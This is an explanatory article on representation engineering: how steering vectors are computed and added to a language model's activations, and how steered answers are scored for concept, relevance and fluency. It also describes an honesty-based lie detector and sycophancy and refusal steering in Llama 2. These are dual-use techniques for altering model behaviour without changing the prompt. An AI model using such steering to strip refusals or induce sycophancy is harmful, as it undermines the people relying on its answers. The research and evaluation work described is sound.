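# Representation engineering for steering language models: how it works, and whether it makes answers verbose or off-target

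## What is representation engineering?

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for inspecting and changing the numbers a language model computes while processing text. A researcher looks for a pattern in those numbers that goes with a concept, such as honesty, formality or weddings, and then strengthens or weakens the pattern while the model generates an answer. In the simplest form, the user's prompt and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) don't change. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as manipulating a model's representations "in order to control its behavior with regard to a concept".

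Representation engineering can need as few as two short prompts to compute a usable pattern, and an operator can turn the effect up, down or off between requests. But the answer often changes in other ways too. It may show the wanted trait but ignore the question, or it may start repeating itself. It is less clear whether the answer also gets longer, because the evidence on length is limited and mixed.

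### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "truthfulness", which splits into "truth", "ful" and "ness". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 rounds. Anything that disturbs the computation can therefore affect the text in every round, and each odd token becomes part of the input for the next round.

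Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open Google models used in much of the steering research, have 26 and 42 layers (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*). The "2B" and "9B" give the approximate number of weights, in billions. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in, a process that *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes as a stream. Part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other tokens, and the rest works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

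A token's *activation* at a given layer is the list of numbers the model computes for it there. The *residual stream* is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, the residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token.

The method is possible because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can add to it too. If the experimenter adds a list of numbers at layer 20, those numbers become part of the input to layer 21 and every layer after it.

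### Concepts as directions

A list of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and adding a second list to it moves the point in some direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in this space. Its best-known evidence is older than today's language models. In 2013, researchers found that the lists of numbers which a small network had learned for individual words obeyed a kind of arithmetic, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write as

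$$\mathrm{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \mathrm{emb}(\text{king}) + v_{\text{male}\to\text{female}}$$

where emb stands for a word's list of numbers. The same vector *v* also leads, roughly, from "man" to "woman". If honesty has a direction in the way that gender does here, then adding that direction to the activations should make the output more honest, and ideally do nothing else.

A good deal of evidence suggests that some concepts work this way. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) lists grammatical categories, names, place, time and truth among the things that simple linear methods can recover from activations. Researchers also found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

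Several language models represent the days of the week as a circle, though, and others represent the numbers in an addition problem as a spiral. These cases refute the strong form of the hypothesis, in which *all* of a model's concepts are directions. No counterexample can refute the weak form, in which *some* concepts are directions, because a defender can always reply that the concept in question was not one of them. Lee and colleagues object to the weak form for this reason, and would rather have researchers state which model, layer, concept and dataset a claim covers.

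Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello. A linear classifier that used the model's activations to label pieces "black" or "white" was right only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations contained the information about the board in both cases, but only the second pair of labels matched a direction. Steering experiments face the same risk, since an experimenter's definition of "formality" may not match any direction in the model. Success with one concept at a middle layer of one model is also weak evidence about a different concept, layer or model.

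Another complication is that a model seems to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Bartoszcze and colleagues point out that pushing along one direction may therefore move the model along others.

### Reading and control

Zou and colleagues divide representation engineering into two parts. One is *reading*, which means finding a concept in a model's activations. In their basic method, they run the model on texts that differ in the concept, record the activations and compute the direction that best accounts for the differences. The position of a new activation along that direction serves as a score for the concept. They used honesty scores to build a lie detector, which flags tokens where the model's output conflicts with its internal representation of the truth.

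Reading a model's activations can reveal information that doesn't show up in its output. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The classifier for the best single head separated true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. The model's written answers were about 40 percentage points less accurate than what classifiers could achieve from its activations.

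*Control* means changing the activations to change the output. Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that reads a concept well may control it poorly. One reason is that a classifier can pick up information that later layers never use. If adding a direction reliably changes behaviour, it is safer to infer that the model uses something along that direction.

Reading does not change the model's answer, so complaints about rambling or irrelevant answers apply only to control. Papers also call control *activation steering* or *activation engineering*, shortened here to *steering*. The *target concept* is the trait, topic or behaviour that the experimenter wants to add or remove. The *steering vector* is the set of numbers added to the activations, and the *steering strength* (α) is the multiplier that scales it. The usual comparison is with the *unsteered model*, which is the same model on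 the same prompt without the intervention.

### How the field began

Similar methods were used earlier in image generation, where by 2016 researchers could shift a picture along a "smile" direction. For text, the Plug and Play Language Model of 2020 used a separate classifier to shift activations toward a chosen attribute. In 2022, another group searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train the models. They had to repeat the search for every new vector.

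Three papers posted between June and October 2023 simplified the idea and gave it its present form. The first, by Li and colleagues, introduced inference-time intervention. They picked out the attention heads that best separated true from false answers, and shifted those heads' activations in the "true" direction at every step of generation. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the truthfulness of a model called Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%. But a model can be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to every question, and Li and colleagues reported that stronger intervention made answers more truthful but less helpful.

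Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used an even simpler method in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the difference to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector it continued with "you are so beautiful". When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

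Zou and colleagues named the field in October 2023. They presented it as a top-down alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. They applied it to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text. To control models, they added vectors to the activations and also trained small add-on modules to shift them. Wehner and colleagues prefer the name "representation engineering" because it also covers changes to the weights.

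A later refinement, *contrastive activation addition*, averages the difference over many pairs of examples instead of using just one, and is now a common baseline. By October 2026, Yang and colleagues had compared 23 methods in a single study, including a few prompting and fine-tuning baselines.

### Other ways to change an answer

Steering is an alternative to older, more familiar tools. The simplest is *prompting*, which changes only the input text, for example by adding "answer formally". The user only needs to be able to send the model text, so prompting works with any commercial chatbot. Yang and colleagues note that a prompt has no setting that makes a behaviour gradually stronger.

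*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) changes the model's weights. The developer collects prompts with model answers and trains the model further until it assigns those answers a high probability. This requires access to the weights, or a provider willing to run the training, and enough computing power to update the whole model. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B only on truthful answers, its predictions on ordinary text became much worse, and they had to mix general text into the training.

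*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a kind of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and learns small corrections to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix, a rank-4 correction means training 12,800 numbers instead of 2.56 million. LoRA still requires access to the weights and example answers to train on.

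*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) differs in its training data. Each example is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model has preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the new model from drifting too far. DPO can update all the weights or only a LoRA correction, and it needs the same access as other fine-tuning.

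Steering requires access to the activations while the model runs. The model's owner has this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open model, but customers who use a model through a commercial service normally do not. This is one reason most published measurements come from open models, typically with 2 to 70 billion weights.

Prompting and steering overlap, because a prompt also changes the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared the two kinds of change and found that a prompt acts strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A fixed vector added at every token pushes equally hard on all of them, whether or not the concept is relevant there. Wehner and colleagues concluded from published comparisons that representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting, but prompting did better in two benchmarks that ran the methods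 side by side, one by Yang and colleagues and an earlier one, *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025).

It also matters what kind of model is being steered. A *base model* has had only the first and largest stage of training, which teaches it to predict the next token of ordinary text. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with another quiz question. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further on requests and good responses, usually by SFT and often with a preference method such as DPO on top, so that it answers. LLaMA-7B is a base model and Alpaca is its instruction-tuned descendant; in the Gemma family, the suffix "-it" marks the tuned versions. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, a base model, so that it continued "I went up to my friend and said" with an episode of a wedding show. That prompt contained no request, so the output could not miss one, as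 a steered instruction-tuned model's answer can.

### A steered answer that misses the question

Wu and colleagues print several answers from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to a request to explain natural selection and how it contributes to evolution and adaptation. They steered the model towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", using a vector they had trained for the purpose. At a strength of 0.2, the answer compares natural selection to a playground game, then begins a sensible list whose first item is variation. The concept barely appears, and Wu and colleagues label this a failure to inject it. At 1.0, the answer opens by describing a vibrant meadow and birds with sunset-coloured feathers, but still returns to evolution.

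At 1.2, the explanation disappears. The model writes about sun and laughter, "like a picnic where every shared moment sparks joy and companionship", then about a gentle breeze, cheerful music and the happiness of friends. The text is fairly fluent and every line includes the target concept, but it never mentions species, inheritance or selection. This is an *off-target answer*, one that no longer addresses the user's request. Wu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

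## How is a steering direction found and applied?

Most steering methods end in the same small calculation. While the model generates an answer, the experimenter takes a token's activation *h* at a chosen layer and replaces it with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *v* is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α moves the activation the opposite way. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, give an example with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They told Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta, that people should eat only dessert at every meal, and asked what it thought. At α = 2 the model called this a great idea. At α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet.

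The experimenter first collects examples of the concept, records the model's activations on them and computes the steering direction *v*. The experimenter then chooses which layer and tokens to apply *v* to, and how strongly.

### Collecting examples and recording activations

Nearly every method starts from texts that show the target concept and others that don't. Experimenters take them from existing datasets, write them by hand or have a language model generate them. Wehner and colleagues recommend matched pairs of texts that differ as little as possible apart from the concept, because any other difference between the two groups can end up in the steering vector.

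Panickssery and colleagues built pairs of prompts that are identical except for the final letter. Each prompt is a multiple-choice question followed by an answer letter. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, and offers (A) for yes and (B) for no. The experimenter has to shuffle the letters, because if "A" always stood for the wanted behaviour, the vector would partly represent "A rather than B".

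Zou and colleagues used two prompt templates. For a concept such as happiness, they gave the model a text and asked how much happiness it contained. For a behaviour such as honesty, they gave the model the same task twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They found that 5 to 128 examples were usually enough.

The large benchmarks need examples for hundreds of concepts, so language models write them. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used 72 positive and 72 negative examples per concept. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive answers, and the Gemma model to be steered wrote the negative ones in response to a separate set of instructions. The two groups therefore differ in author and subject as well as in the concept, and a vector computed from them may pick up all three differences. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by having a single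 model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both answers to the same instruction. But both teams told the model to relate the positive answer to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", so a vector trained to reproduce these answers learns from texts in which coherence was secondary.

Some methods need more examples than others. Yang and colleagues repeated their training with 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept instead of 144. With only a few examples, difference of means kept a relatively large part of its full effect, although that effect is modest. ReFT-r1, a trained method described below, needed more data to get close to its best results.

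The experimenter then runs the model on every text and saves activations. Panickssery and colleagues saved the activation at the answer letter, the only place where the paired prompts differ. Zou and colleagues saved activations at the last token of the prompt for concepts, but at every token of the response for behaviours, because they argued that a model can be honest or dishonest with each new word.

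### Difference of means

The simplest vector is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here *H*⁺ and *H*⁻ are the two sets of saved activations. With matched pairs, the formula gives the average difference within pairs, which is the vector used in contrastive activation addition. Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector uses a single pair. Averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels much of what is peculiar to individual prompts. The calculation only requires running the model forwards, and Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

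An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how a side effect can get in. Suppose that the first coordinate tracks formality and the second tracks how long the answer will be. Two formal examples have activations (3, 2) and (5, 0), which average (4, 1). Two plain examples have (1, 1) and (1, −1), which average (1, 0). Subtracting gives

$$v = (4,1) - (1,0) = (3,1)$$

The second coordinate of *v* is nonzero because the formal examples happened to be longer on average. Adding *v* at strength 1 to the activation (1, 2) from a new prompt gives (4, 3). Formality rises from 1 to 4, as intended, but length also rises, from 2 to 3. The activation's *norm*, its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates), grows from about 2.2 to 5.

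If the experimenter had chosen formal examples that matched the plain ones in length, say (3, 1) and (5, −1), the vector would have been (3, 0) and the length coordinate would have stayed at 2. Real activations have thousands of unlabelled coordinates, so nobody can spot the unwanted part by looking at the vector. Only measurements of the output can show whether real formality vectors also push the model towards longer answers.

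To check the procedure, Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels on the examples, computed a difference of means from the two random groups, and steered with the resulting vector. Any effect of this vector must come from the disturbance that steering causes, since the shuffled labels carry no information about the concept.

### Linear artificial tomography and linear probes

*Linear artificial tomography* (LAT) is the reading method of Zou and colleagues. It also starts from differences between paired activations, but looks for the direction in which those differences vary most. For pairs numbered *i*,

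$$d_i = (-1)^i\,(a_i^+ - a_i^-), \qquad v = \underset{\|w\|=1}{\arg\max}\; \mathrm{Var}_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

where *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the activations for the two versions of a prompt. The dot product *w* · *d* multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, which measures how far *d* extends along *w*. The solution is the first principal component, a standard tool of statistics. The factor (−1)^i reverses every second difference. Without it, the method would fail, because principal component analysis first subtracts the average, and the average difference is exactly what the experimenter is after.

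The method does not determine the direction's sign, because *v* and −*v* capture the same variation. Zou and colleagues therefore used a few labelled examples to find which sign corresponds to more of the concept. Wehner and colleagues raise the deeper problem that the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that separates the two groups. The AxBench version is weaker than the original because it pairs activations at random, ignoring their labels, so many pairs contain two positive examples or two negative ones.

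Zou and colleagues tried a variant that computes a new vector for every prompt. They run the model on the user's input with two opposite instructions, such as to answer truthfully or untruthfully, and use the difference in activations at each layer as the vector. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a fixed LAT vector raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model from 35.9% to 42.4%. The prompt-specific vectors raised it to 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation as the unsteered model.

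A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts from an activation whether the text shows the concept. Training adjusts its weights *w* to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y_i,\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(h_i \cdot w)\big)$$

where *y* is 1 for tokens from positive examples and 0 for the others. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, and binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the right label. The experimenter then steers with *v* = *w*. A probe's training never involves the model's output, which is another reason why good reading doesn't guarantee good control. Wehner and colleagues add that a probe's weights give a direction but not how far an activation must move to get from one group to the other. In the best-known version of inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues used probes only to choose the attention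 heads, and took the direction itself from a difference of means.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. In outline,

$$f_j(h) = \sigma(h \cdot e_j + b_j), \qquad h \approx b + \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j$$

The encoder vectors *e* determine how strongly each entry, or *feature*, responds to an activation. The function σ sets most responses to zero, and the decoder vectors *d* rebuild the activation from the nonzero responses. To steer towards feature *j*, the experimenter uses its decoder vector, *v* = *d*ⱼ. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a feature of this kind.

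Training an autoencoder takes a very large set of activations, but it yields thousands of candidate vectors at once and doesn't need examples of any particular concept. It is then difficult to decide what each feature stands for. Usually a language model labels each feature after reading texts that activate it strongly. Wehner and colleagues warn that these texts do not always predict how the feature affects steering, and that an autoencoder may have no feature for the desired concept. Wu and colleagues also tried picking the feature that best separated their labelled examples, but features picked this way steered slightly worse than those chosen by feature label.

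### Vectors trained on the model's output

The remaining methods freeze the model's weights and adjust *v* by gradient descent until the steered model is likely to produce the example answers.

A *supervised steering vector* (SSV) has the plainest objective. For an instruction *x* with a positive answer of *n* tokens, the experimenter looks for the vector that makes the answer most probable:

$$\min_{v}\; -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\; h \leftarrow h + v\big)$$

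The arrow means that *v* is added to every activation *h* at the chosen layer while the model computes the probabilities. The loss is the same one used in supervised fine-tuning, but here it trains only the few thousand numbers in *v* instead of the model's billions of weights.

*Rank-one representation fine-tuning* (ReFT-r1), which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to produce it. Its detection score for token *i* is

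$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot v)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the method adds *v* to every token, multiplied by the average of the *k* highest scores in the text:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{TopK}} s_j\Big)\, v$$

The objective combines the loss for producing the answer with a penalty on all the other scores:

$$\min_{v}\; -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\; h \leftarrow h'\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \mathrm{TopK}} |s_i|$$

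The penalty, weighted by λ, keeps the detector's output low on most tokens, so *v* must align with activations where the concept occurs. Yang and colleagues used *k* = 8 and λ = 0.005. After training, the experimenter keeps only *v* and adds it at a fixed strength, as with any other steering vector.

### Preference-trained steering

Both of those objectives reward the model for writing the steered answer, but neither penalises it for also finding the ordinary answer likely. *Reference-free Preference Steering* (RePS), from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trains on the contrast between the two. Each training example has an instruction *x*, an ordinary answer *y* and an answer *y*ᶜ that includes the concept. With the vector added, the method compares how likely the model finds each answer:

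$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{steer}}(y^c \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\text{steer}}(y \mid x)$$

It then makes the reverse comparison with the concept removed:

$$\Delta^{-} = \frac{\beta^{-}}{|y|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y^c \mid x)$$

In the first line the activations are *h* + α*v*. In the second they are

$$h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot v)}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

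which deletes whatever part of the activation points along *v* and leaves it alone if it points the other way. Training maximises both margins together:

$$\min_{v}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta^{+}) + \log \sigma(\Delta^{-})\big]$$

where σ is now the sigmoid function and 𝔼 the average over the training examples. The second margin prepares the same vector for suppressing the concept.

Dividing by the token counts, |*y*| and |*y*ᶜ|, averages the log-probability per token so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. An answer's log-probability is a sum with one negative term per token, so without the division, a long answer would score lower than a short one even if their tokens were equally likely.

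The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y*ᶜ | *x*), computed under the unsteered model. β⁻ is defined the same way with the two answers swapped. An unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a programming answer, so β⁺ is large and training puts more weight on making that answer more likely.

An earlier preference method, bi-directional preference optimisation, measures both answers against the unsteered model, much as DPO does. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this keeps the vector too close to ordinary behaviour to produce unusual answers, and they left the comparison out of RePS. The RePS loss therefore has no term that penalises drift from the unsteered model, and only the training answers determine what should stay the same.

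They also draw α at random from a set of strengths during training, so that the vector works at more than one of them. They report that this made training much more stable.

### Training-free and learned directions

The main difference between these methods is whether the model's output plays any part in computing the vector.

| Source of the vector | What determines *v* | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Gap between two average activations | Training-free |
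| LAT | Greatest variation among differences | Training-free |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | One entry in a dictionary learned beforehand | Training-free for each new concept |
| Linear probe | Weights of a classifier | Trained, but only to classify |
| SSV | Probability of positive answers | Learned |
| ReFT-r1 | Probability of positive answers, plus detection | Learned |
| RePS | Margin between steered and ordinary answers | Learned |

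The probe fits neither group well. Yang and colleagues count it among the optimised methods because gradient descent produces it, but like difference of means, it is found without using the text the model writes. They point out that directions computed from activation statistics or taken from an autoencoder do not directly constrain how behaviour will change. A learned vector has at least been tested for its effect on behaviour, on about 72 example answers.

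### Choosing the layer

A layer can be too early or too late for steering. In the early layers, the model may not yet represent features such as whether a text is a refusal. Near the end, few layers remain to turn the added vector into a sensible sentence.

Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer of two Llama 2 chat models, at strengths of 1 and −1, on 50 new questions per behaviour. Steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model, a little before the middle of each. Activations for the two kinds of answer began to separate about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the change was abrupt, with no clear separation at layer 9 and a visible one at layer 10.

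A topic may need less processing than a behaviour. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the wedding vector of Turner and colleagues already worked at the first layer and was most effective at layer 6. That is only one topic in an old model, but in AxBench, which covers a broader set of concepts, difference of means also scored higher at the earlier layer in both models. Wu and colleagues rated answers from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency combined. The method scored 0.297 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.178 at layer 20. In the 9B model, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31.

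Yang and colleagues steered both Gemma models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger. If a method does better on the larger model, the reason may be the model's size or the relative depth of the steered layer.

Steering at several layers is also possible, but the changes interact. A vector added at layer 10 alters the activations at layer 15, so a layer-15 vector computed from the unsteered model may no longer be suitable. In their prompt-specific method, Zou and colleagues addressed this by starting at the earliest layer and recomputing the vector for each later one.

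### Choosing the tokens

Turner and colleagues added their vector to the first few tokens of the prompt, so it affects the generated tokens only indirectly, through attention to those positions. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt, so it acts directly on each generated token. The AxBench methods change the activations of both the prompt and the generated tokens.

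According to Wehner and colleagues, steering every generated token can be more effective but also damages the model's other abilities more. Some researchers steer only the last token of the prompt and hope the effect lasts through the answer. Others vary the strength from token to token, or steer only where the text requires it.

### Choosing the strength

A strength of 2 in one paper may not be comparable to a strength of 2 in another, because researchers measure α in different units. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means by α, so α = 1 moves an activation by the full gap between the two averages. Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. Wu and colleagues scale most of their vectors to a norm of 1, then multiply by the highest concept score found in a set of texts, so a factor of 1 adds as much of the concept as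 the strongest example contained. Yang and colleagues tested factors from 0.2 to 5 for difference of means but from 2 to 50 for RePS.

Steering strengths don't transfer between layers either. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) found that activation norms in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, grow steeply from layer to layer. A vector large enough to overwhelm the activations at an early layer may therefore barely change them at a late one.

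As with the natural-selection answers, too low a strength does little and too high a strength ruins the text. Panickssery and colleagues tried a wide range of multipliers, found that large ones lowered the quality of the text, and used only smaller ones. Some effects of steering can also reverse direction as the strength α grows, instead of rising steadily until the text collapses. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) predicted such reversals by deriving how strength affects the probability of the next token and the presence of the concept, and its experiments on eleven language models supported the predictions.

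Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 autoencoder features related to social bias and political ideology. For all 29, steering factors between −5 and 5 did not significantly lower the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But MMLU doesn't test whether long answers stay on topic, so the safe range for open-ended writing may be narrower.

In practice, experimenters try a series of strengths and keep the best. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated answers to ten instructions at 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose a strength, and reported the score on the other five. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method when they tested how well methods generalise and how much data they need. Choosing a strength for each concept overstates a method's usefulness more than choosing one for all concepts, because a user with a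 new concept would have to repeat the search.

### Clamping, projecting out and rotating

Unlike addition, some operations make a change that depends on the original activation *h*. They are easiest to write with the unit vector *u* = *v*/‖*v*‖, which has the same direction as *v* and a norm of 1. The dot product *h* · *u* is the amount of the concept already present in *h*.

*Clamping* sets that amount to a fixed value *c*:

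$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot u)\,u$$

Clamping greatly increases the concept's strength in an activation that has little of it, and reduces the strength in one that has more than *c*. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment clamped its feature, whereas AxBench used addition, including for autoencoder features.

*Projecting out* is clamping to zero:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

It removes the concept and needs no strength setting, so it cannot remove only part of the concept or push towards its opposite.

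*Rotating* turns the activation towards *v* without changing its norm. In Vu and Nguyen's method, the user sets an angle within a fixed plane that contains the concept direction and one other axis. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes spherical steering, which starts from the difference of means and rotates an activation only if it is close enough to the opposite of the target concept.

The invented activation (1, 2) and the formality vector (3, 1) show how much the choice matters:

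| Operation | Formality | Length | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Add *v* | 4 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Clamp to the level of the average formal example | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Project out *v* | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Rotate by the same angle as addition does (27°) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

In this example, addition and clamping both raise the length coordinate. Rotation also has a side effect on length, but it lowers the coordinate, from 2 to 1.3. This is because rotation keeps the norm fixed, so increasing one coordinate reduces the other.

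The case for rotation is that current models such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale each activation to a standard size before attention and before the rest of the layer, so these parts respond to its direction and hardly at all to its norm. Vu and Nguyen conclude that direction is what matters. But each later layer adds its output to the unscaled activation in the residual stream. If steering has doubled the norm, the same output turns the activation less than it otherwise would. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two effects in seven language models. They found that concepts were represented mainly in the angle, as supporters of rotation had assumed, but that the norm still affected how stable steering was and what it did to later computation. They recommend setting angle and norm separately,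 since a single α changes both at once.

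## How is a steered answer judged?

Researchers usually let the steered model write freely and have a second language model grade the answer. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which presents a steering method, describes this as the standard setting. The most widely used grading scheme comes from AxBench, in which Wu and colleagues took requests from AlpacaEval, a public set of open-ended instructions, and had GPT-4o-mini give each steered answer three scores.

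| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept expression | Concept absent | Present, but minimal or awkward | Clearly and naturally worked in |
| Instruction relevance | Unrelated to the instruction | Slightly or indirectly related | Clearly and directly related |
| Fluency | Incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Almost perfect |

Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt that asked for one overall rating, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a model could otherwise do well with disconnected fragments that mention both the concept and the topic.

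The judge's instructions define relevance and fluency more narrowly than their names suggest. Relevance depends only on the topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness", and fluency doesn't depend on whether the text is complete or relevant. A paragraph about natural selection that never explains it could therefore get 2 on both. In one sample, a model steered with an autoencoder feature wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praised the variety of the attendees. The judge gave this answer 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency. None of the three scores measures whether an answer is correct or whether it is longer than necessary.

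### Combining the scores

The overall score is the harmonic mean of concept expression *C*, instruction relevance *I* and fluency *F*:

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

with *O* = 0 if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Scores of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A fluent answer full of the target concept therefore earns nothing if it ignores the question.

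An otherwise perfect answer that lacks the concept also gets 0, because its scores are 0, 2 and 2. That makes sense for measuring successful steering, but it makes the overall score a poor measure of harm to the answer. A zero can mean that steering did nothing, that the answer went off-target or that the text became incoherent. A score of 1.5 could likewise come from weak expression of the concept, a loose connection to the question or clumsy prose.

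Averaging each component score across answers before combining them can also mislead. Suppose one answer's component scores are 2, 0 and 2, and another's are 0, 2 and 2. The component averages are 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, yet both answers have an overall score of 0. Yang and colleagues avoid this by computing the overall score for each answer before averaging.

The composite score for side effects is the average drop across eleven measures, including relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. Each drop is the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts, divided by the measure's range. This average can hide a severe problem in one area. If relevance fell from 2 to 0, its full range, and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 1/11, or about 0.09. The relevance score by itself is more useful for checking whether answers stay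 on topic.

Other studies grade answers as pass or fail. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a steered answer to a general question succeeds if it expresses the target and remains normal, readable text. The answer doesn't have to address the question, so many answers could be off-topic even when the success rate is high.

### Choosing a strength and testing it

These scores all depend on the steering strength. Wu and colleagues chose the strength on one set of instructions and reported the score on another. With 14 strengths and only five answers at each, some strength will probably do well by luck, so the highest score on the first set would be too high.

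Yang and colleagues used one steering strength per method and chose it on the same prompts they used for evaluation. They acknowledge that this may make the chosen settings look somewhat better than they are.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested whether such choices carry over to new questions. The study used contrastive activation addition to steer seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each behaviour and direction, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit, then tested the same strength on new questions. Steering shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.125 on the original questions and 0.124 on the new ones.

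The limits on side effects held up less well on the new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Raj cautions that some failures at the strictest limit may come from statistical uncertainty rather than real damage. Still, a strength that looks harmless on the prompts used to choose it needs to be tested on new ones.

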